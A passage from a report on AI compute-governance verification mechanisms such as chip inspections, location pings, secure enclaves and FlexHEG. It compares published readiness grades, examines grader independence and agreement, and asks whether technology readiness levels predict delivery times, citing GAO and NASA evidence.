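The three groups agree most closely on data-centre inspections, which all of them put in their top category, but their grades are not independent. Scher is an author of the first two papers. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' High rating for the grade, and the second opinion Ansari considered came from Wasil and colleagues, whose paper Peter Barnett also co-wrote.

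The overlap matters because graders who rely on one another can repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose each grader wrongly calls an unready mechanism ready one time in five. Three independent graders would all make that mistake about the same mechanism less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the second and third copied the first, all three would be wrong 20% of the time. The real case lies between these extremes, since each group also used its own judgement.

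Independent graders can agree because they share an assumption. All three groups graded inspections mainly on whether inspections require new technology, so their agreement is no evidence that inspectors would find hidden chips.

The grades for FlexHEG have a similar weakness. All three papers cite Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the device. Ansari quotes the designers' confidence that some variant is technically feasible and their warning that early versions may have to compromise on security. The designers know the device best, but they also have a reason to be optimistic about it, and all three grades rely on their description rather than on separate examinations of the device.

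Some overlap is unavoidable because the field is small. Scher and Thiergart, for example, thank Barnett, Abecassis and Petrie, among others, for discussion or feedback. Overlap is better than graders ignoring one another's work, but a grader who adopts someone else's rating should mark it as adopted so that readers do not count it twice. Relying on earlier papers can also repeat outdated facts, such as Ansari's limit on multi-GPU enclaves.

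### Comparing the order instead of the labels

No reliable method converts a "High" into a "near-term", but two graders who use different labels may still rank mechanisms in the same order. The simplest test is to compare their rankings of two mechanisms at a time. If both graders rank inspections above FlexHEG, for example, that pair is in the same order. If they rank the two in opposite orders, the pair is reversed. If either grader gives both mechanisms the same grade, the pair is tied and can't be used to tell whether the graders agree on the order.

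The counts below use one entry from each cell of the earlier table. For Scher and Thiergart, the location entry is pings and the training transcript entry is re-running. For Ansari, the counts use the grade for the registry itself rather than the analysis of trade data, and the lower grade for enclaves. They use Ansari's software grade for location in the comparison with Scher and Thiergart, and the hardware grade in the comparison with Barnett and colleagues. The last column shows how often there would be no reversals if one grader had assigned the same number of each label at random.

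| Graders | Mechanisms | Pairs | Same order | Reversed | Tied | No reversals by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart; Ansari | 6 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 5% |
| Scher and Thiergart; Barnett and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Barnett and colleagues; Ansari | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 17% |

No two mechanisms are ranked in opposite orders in any of the comparisons. This holds even for location tracking, which Scher and Thiergart rated High and Barnett and colleagues rated Low. FlexHEG is the only mechanism in this comparison that Scher and Thiergart put below location tracking, and Barnett and colleagues rated both Low.

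This is weak evidence because there are so few mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart gave High to three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three mechanisms from six, and only one avoids a reversal with Ansari's order, so random labels would avoid one 5% of the time. When Scher and Thiergart's grades are compared with those of Barnett and colleagues, random labels would do just as well half the time.

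Random labelling is also too easy a standard to beat. Anyone who knows the field would grade a visit by inspectors as more ready than a device that needs new hardware, even without any special skill at grading readiness. And the calculation wrongly treats the graders as independent.

The result also depends on which entries are compared. Ansari grades attestation with commercial enclaves "near-term" and tamper-resistant location tracking "requires R&D." If these two entries replaced the ones in the first comparison, only five pairs would be in the same order and one would be reversed, because Scher and Thiergart rank location tracking above enclaves.

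The rankings support one rough division, with registries, inspections and simple pings ahead of enclaves, proof of training and FlexHEG. A government could use that division to decide what to try first, but it could not use these grades to choose between enclaves and FlexHEG for research funding, because Scher and Thiergart rated both Medium and Ansari put both under "requires R&D".

### Do trained assessors agree with one another?

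Readiness is also hard to grade consistently outside governance research. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports interviews with 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google. It identifies 15 problems with using TRLs, two of which concern the validity of the grades: assessors are subjective and the definitions are imprecise.

Grades are subjective partly because the people assigning them can have a stake in the result. The person who knows a technology best is often its developer, who may be optimistic, want funding or hope to avoid scrutiny. A manager at the tractor maker John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that whoever favours a technology inevitably gives it a higher TRL than everyone else.

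Assessors with no stake in the result can also differ, because words such as "demonstration" and "validation" leave room for interpretation. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, reviewers would read the same definition before a meeting, and then one would ask for a physical test while another thought a simulation was enough. Divisions of Alstom, which makes power systems, used at least three versions of the scale. The interviews show how such disagreements arise but don't measure how common they are.

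NASA has also had difficulty getting consistent grades from its own scale. Its 2023 slides describe technologists who overestimate readiness and flight projects that are too averse to risk. NASA also reports that assessments varied between its research centres, and that proposal review boards judged readiness differently from one call for proposals to the next.

*Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, by Leete, Romero and colleagues, gives a more detailed account. In 2011, NASA's Earth Science Division noticed significant inconsistencies between the TRLs that instrument teams had given their own instruments, which made it hard to compare proposed missions. In 2013, the teams behind 14 instruments filled in a common workbook, and a panel drawn mainly from three NASA centres reviewed their answers. The instruments ranged from TRL 4 to TRL 7.

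The workbook did not remove the differences. One team gave routine flight software the lowest TRL in its instrument because nobody had started writing it. The panel counted this as an error, since a technology is not immature just because routine work on it hasn't started.

The teams also found the workbook's yes-or-no questions hard to follow consistently, and they rarely cited test reports in their justifications. The panel later replaced the questions with separate columns for the tested item, the test environment, the performance achieved and the documentation. The lowest number in the row becomes the TRL. Assessors who disagree can then find the column where they differ.

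Local conventions can make grades differ too. Leete and colleagues describe one at NASA's Goddard centre, where an electronics box gets TRL 6 if engineers can build it by conventional methods from parts already qualified for the relevant environment. A grader who didn't know this convention might insist on testing the finished box first.

Leete and colleagues do not report how often the panel's TRLs matched the teams' own, and the results for individual missions are confidential. The closest measurement of agreement is for a related scale. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%.

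The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing scores at random on a four-level scale would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The weighted kappa, which adjusts for chance and counts small disagreements less heavily, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how steeply the penalty rises with the size of the disagreement. The sample is small, so the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%.

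In that test, assessors repeatedly disagreed about how much credit to give security checks that a project's documentation described but its software did not enforce automatically. Graders of AI governance would recognize the problem. Ansari and the outside engineer disagreed over a partly built system for much the same reason. In both cases, a more precise description of what to grade would probably help more than better training in the scale.

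### What a grade has to state

Most of the differences between published grades come from information that the label leaves out. To be comparable with another grade, a readiness grade needs to state at least:

1. the mechanism and version, including the parts that the grader treated as essential;
2. the claim it has to support, such as "this chip is not in a restricted country";
3. the opponent's resources and access, especially whether the opponent owns the device;
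4. the scale and its definitions, since even TRL definitions vary enough for GAO to devote an appendix of its guide to different organisations' versions;
5. the most advanced test behind the grade, with its conditions, its results and who ran it;
6. the date of that test as well as the date of the grade;
7. who assigned the grade, any interest they have in the mechanism, and which other grades they relied on.

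A readiness grade should be separate from any estimate of how long the remaining work will take and from the political will and staffing that estimate assumes. NASA's systems engineering handbook assesses a technology's maturity first and the difficulty of advancing it separately. Scher and Thiergart's "High, 2–4 years" mixes the two, because their "High" is a judgement about the work that remains.

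A full entry for location verification might read, "Pings using the H100's existing key are at TRL 4 on the standard definitions for showing that a chip is outside a restricted country when the opponent is a commercial reseller. This grade is based on a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald reported in 2026 without measurements." If the opponent were a state, the grade would be TRL 2. Because each entry names the opponent, a reader could see that the two grades do not conflict.

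Each set of published grades comes with part of the information needed to compare them. Scher and Thiergart state their assumptions about opponents and politics clearly but give only brief notes on most mechanisms. Barnett and colleagues define their labels but do not set out the evidence for each grade. Ansari provides a paragraph of evidence for every mechanism but mostly analyses opponents separately from the grades.

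Another grader could still disagree with a complete entry. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), which adapts the scale to autonomous spacecraft, points out that a system's advocates, its testers, its operators and the people who use its results all have to decide whether to trust it. A treaty has a similar range of interested parties, including rival governments, so it would be worth having teams from different countries grade the same evidence separately before they discuss it.

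Such an exercise would take little work compared with building any of the mechanisms. If two teams graded 20 mechanisms against three opponents each, they would produce 60 pairs of grades, which would let them estimate their rate of exact agreement to within about 13 percentage points at best, because grades for the same mechanism are likely to be related. The teams could then compare their reasons for each mismatched pair to see whether they disagreed about the evidence or had again graded different things.

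## Do readiness grades predict when a technology will be delivered?

Readiness grades are better at predicting delays than delivery dates. In US weapons and space programmes, projects that began with immature technology tended to run further behind schedule, but technologies at the same level took anywhere from weeks to decades to advance. Most forecasts that accompany AI governance grades cannot be checked yet, because they assume an effort governments have not made or cover periods that have not ended.

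### Weapons programmes that started early

The report that led the US Defense Department to TRLs, GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), examined 23 technologies from six companies and five weapons programmes. Managers estimated what TRL each technology had reached when it joined a product. GAO gave cost and schedule results for four of the products:

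| Product | TRL of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The pattern is clear, but these products provide only four outcomes for 13 of the technologies, since every technology in the Comanche shares the Comanche's delay. GAO also chose companies known for developing products quickly, and some of the weapons programmes it chose had known problems. The managers graded their technologies afterwards, so they may have remembered the troublesome ones as less mature. Changes to the Comanche programme's scope, funding and pace also added to its cost and delay.

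Later reviews covered more programmes. In 2006 GAO reviewed 52 and found that average development costs had grown by 34.9% in those that began with immature technologies and 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. In its 2007 review, the figures were 32.3% and 2.6%. The two reviews probably share many programmes, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Other research has found stronger evidence linking technology maturity to delays than to costs. *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012) took a random sample of 32 weapons systems from the 54 with enough data, and fitted curves relating technology maturity to delay and to growth in unit cost, up to the design review. Both curves had an R² of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani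 and colleagues, 2015), which studied the development phase, found a link between technology maturity and schedule but none with cost. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was related to both schedule and cost.

In a dissertation with the same title, Katz adds that there was no good evidence that the Defense Department's own maturity guidance, which differs from GAO's, affected either outcome. Research programmes show a similar split. *An Analysis of Science and Technology Program Performance* found that those with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth.

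### Easier projects start higher

None of these studies assigned mature and immature technologies to programmes at random, so the differences may have other causes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers programmes meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 such programmes began with technologies at TRL 6 or lower. Eight of those 18 are still under way, and seven of the eight have yet to mature those technologies. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX, a fighter that began with critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft already in service, so it would probably have been an easier project whatever the TRL of its technologies.

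Good management could also explain part of the pattern. A company patient enough to finish a technology before designing a product around it may run the rest of the project better too.

GAO reported in 1999 that weapons programmes adopted unproven technologies because unique features helped them win funding. The same competition for money could lead managers to promise unrealistically early delivery dates. Part of any later delay would then come from the original promise rather than the technology.

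### Spacecraft schedules

The most direct study of TRLs and delay is by Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, which they published as a journal article the following year. They compared planned and actual durations for 28 NASA programmes:

slippage = (actual duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration

Average slippage was 78% for programmes that started at TRL 4, 57% at TRL 5, 20% at TRL 6, 19% at TRL 7 and 7% at TRL 8. At those rates, a five-year plan would take almost nine years if it began at TRL 4, and about five years and four months if it began at TRL 8.

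The averages hide a lot of variation. At every level, including TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues report an R² of 0.94, but they fitted their curve to the five averages, which removes the differences between programmes at the same level. According to *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014), Edmund Conrow repeated the calculations, adjusted for the small amount of data, and got an R² of 0.52 in one case and 0.02 in another.

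Each programme's TRL was also an average of its components' levels, weighted by cost and rounded down, although the scale is only ordinal.

Even if a technology's TRL predicted schedule slippage perfectly, it would not give a delivery date. Slippage measures the error in the first schedule, so a programme that plans for 15 years and takes 15 has none. The result is a good reason to add a generous margin to any schedule for immature technology, but planners still have to estimate the schedule itself.

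### Why a level is not a date

A TRL records what tests have shown, but a delivery date depends on the work that remains. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that a technology at TRL 6 can still need long and expensive development, while one at TRL 2 may be easy to develop. Jackson, Ho and colleagues likewise note in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (2015) that the size of the step between levels can vary between technologies.

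El-Khoury and Kenley reanalysed interviews about 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA. The step from TRL 5 to TRL 6 took a median of one year, but times ranged from about five weeks to 22 years. The tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel so that it can take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane, took the longest. All 19 technologies eventually reached at least TRL 6, so the data leave out projects that failed earlier.

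Twelve of the technologies have complete records up to TRL 9. For these, the spread (standard deviation) of the time remaining was more than 10 years at TRL 5 and 5.6 years at TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley take the general decline as support for GAO's view that risk falls as technology matures. But the sharp drop at TRL 6 comes almost entirely from the tiltrotor. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at TRL 5 and 4.4 at TRL 6, so passing TRL 6 hardly made the finishing date more predictable for the other 11 technologies.

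Technologies that moved quickly through one early step usually moved quickly through the next, but only up to about TRL 5. The time they took after that had almost no relation to their early speed, perhaps because a different organisation had taken over. Most AI governance mechanisms are still below TRL 5, so a quick first prototype is weak evidence that the final product will come quickly.

When a technology is delivered can depend more on money and demand than on technical difficulty. GAO reported in 1999 that the Defense Department did not usually fund its research organisations to take technology beyond TRL 5, so a promising device could stall there until a weapons programme adopted it. Ford's voice-activated car controls spent about a decade between TRL 3 and TRL 5. Then processors became fast enough, memory became cheap and customers wanted more functions with fewer distractions. The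 controls reached TRL 8 two years later and appeared in cars in the 1999 model year. The team designing a Jaguar rejected Ford's night vision technology at TRL 8 because it cost too much.

Much of the demand for a governance mechanism has to come from a law, a treaty or a large customer. A chip company has little reason to finish a device that restricts its own customers unless someone requires it. A mechanism could therefore stay at TRL 4 for ten years and then reach the market in two more, without any scientific advance.

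Data from past programmes can still improve a forecast. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022) combines past TRL and milestone data to simulate a range of possible schedules for US nuclear weapons programmes. AI governance has no comparable record, because no treaty verification device for AI has gone through all the levels.

### The FlexHEG forecast

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* forecast prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was "a consolidated R&D effort". If that effort had ended at the close of 2025, the least mature components would have had about 16 months to go from TRL 2 to the memo's goal of TRL 7.

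That would have been unusually fast. The 12 NASA technologies with complete records took a median of 7.5 years to get from TRL 2 to TRL 7. Only the Surface Movement Advisor, a tool for managing aircraft on the ground at airports, took less than 16 months. Electronics may well develop faster than aircraft parts, but secure hardware also has to survive attacks, which most of the NASA technologies did not have to do.

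The complete device is still at about TRL 2, well short of the goal. The memo does not specify how much money or how many people a consolidated effort would need, so it is harder to tell whether the forecast was wrong. The memo invited teams to send short proposals and expected one or more funders to open calls soon, but it was not itself a funding call. The forecast's main condition was not met unless funders had committed something like Petrie and Aarne's $10–100 million by early 2025.

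### Forecasts that are not yet due

Scher and Thiergart's estimates, given as ranges of years, assume an emergency effort that governments have not made. The table counts those years from November 2024, when they published the estimates.

| Mechanism | Forecast period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by inspection | By November 2025 | No treaty inspectorate exists |
| Checking training by re-running it | November 2025 to November 2029 | Laboratory tests on fairly small models |
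| Secure enclaves | November 2025 to November 2028 | On sale, but vulnerable to an owner with physical access |
| Location verification by pings | November 2026 to November 2028 | Commercial tools in wide use, but not shown to resist a state |
| FlexHEG | November 2026 to November 2029 | Some parts tested; complete device at about TRL 2 |

Only the inspection forecast has passed its latest date. Such forecasts are hard to disprove, because Scher and Thiergart could fairly reply that governments never tried to set up inspections, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence of how long that would take.

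Location verification has advanced without an emergency because export controls gave Nvidia a commercial reason to offer a tool. This is mild evidence that two to four years was a reasonable estimate for the simple version, but it does not support the estimate for a version that can withstand attacks by a state.

Ansari repeats a 2024 forecast that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. The forecast has no start date, because it counts from when leading chip companies begin serious work. If they began in January 2027, development would end between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and deployment between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Even if deployment ended in mid-2032, that would be around the time when, in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, governments lose much of their leverage over chipmaking.

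All these forecasts would be easier to check if they started from a specific event and ended with a specific test. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 60% chance that an interlock will survive a published attack by an independent laboratory within 24 months of the signing of a $20 million contract. The forecast would be void if nobody signed the contract; otherwise, anyone could check the result 24 months after the signing.

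### How much time could AI save?

AI systems now do a large amount of engineering work, so estimates from 2024 may be too long for some tasks. The gains are likely to be greatest for products that are mainly software, such as FlexHEG's update process or the programs that compare re-run training with a developer's log, because an AI system can write and test many versions without waiting for a factory.

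Using AI to speed up development would shorten the total time for on-chip mechanisms only to a limited extent, because the estimate that Ansari repeats includes four years of deployment. If AI halved the development time in that estimate, to between nine months and two years, the total would fall from 5.5–8 years to 4.75–6 years, a reduction of 14–25%. Even with no development time, the total would be four years.

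Better design software can shorten fabrication only a little. AI may catch errors before a design goes to the factory, which could avoid a second attempt, but the factory still needs months to make the chips. Replacing installed chips takes longer because it depends on how many new chips factories can produce and when owners will give up the old ones. Faster AI progress could make old chips obsolete sooner, or make computing power so valuable that owners keep every chip running.

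Adversarial testing is the hardest step to predict. AI can search code for flaws quickly, but a physical attack still takes chips, laboratory equipment and skilled people. Attackers can use AI too, so a mechanism may have to pass a harder test than its designers planned for. A rival government would also want to run its own tests, even if the developer's AI had finished the first set quickly.

Organisations can be slow to use better tools as well. In its 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 weapons programmes about digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that update with real data and can reduce the need for physical prototypes. Only four were developing or planning a complete one that met GAO's standards. An Army air-defence programme that had not decided whether to build one cited the initial cost of software tools, data systems and skilled staff. Meanwhile, the average expected time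 from the start of a major weapons programme to its first usable capability had risen to just over 12 years.
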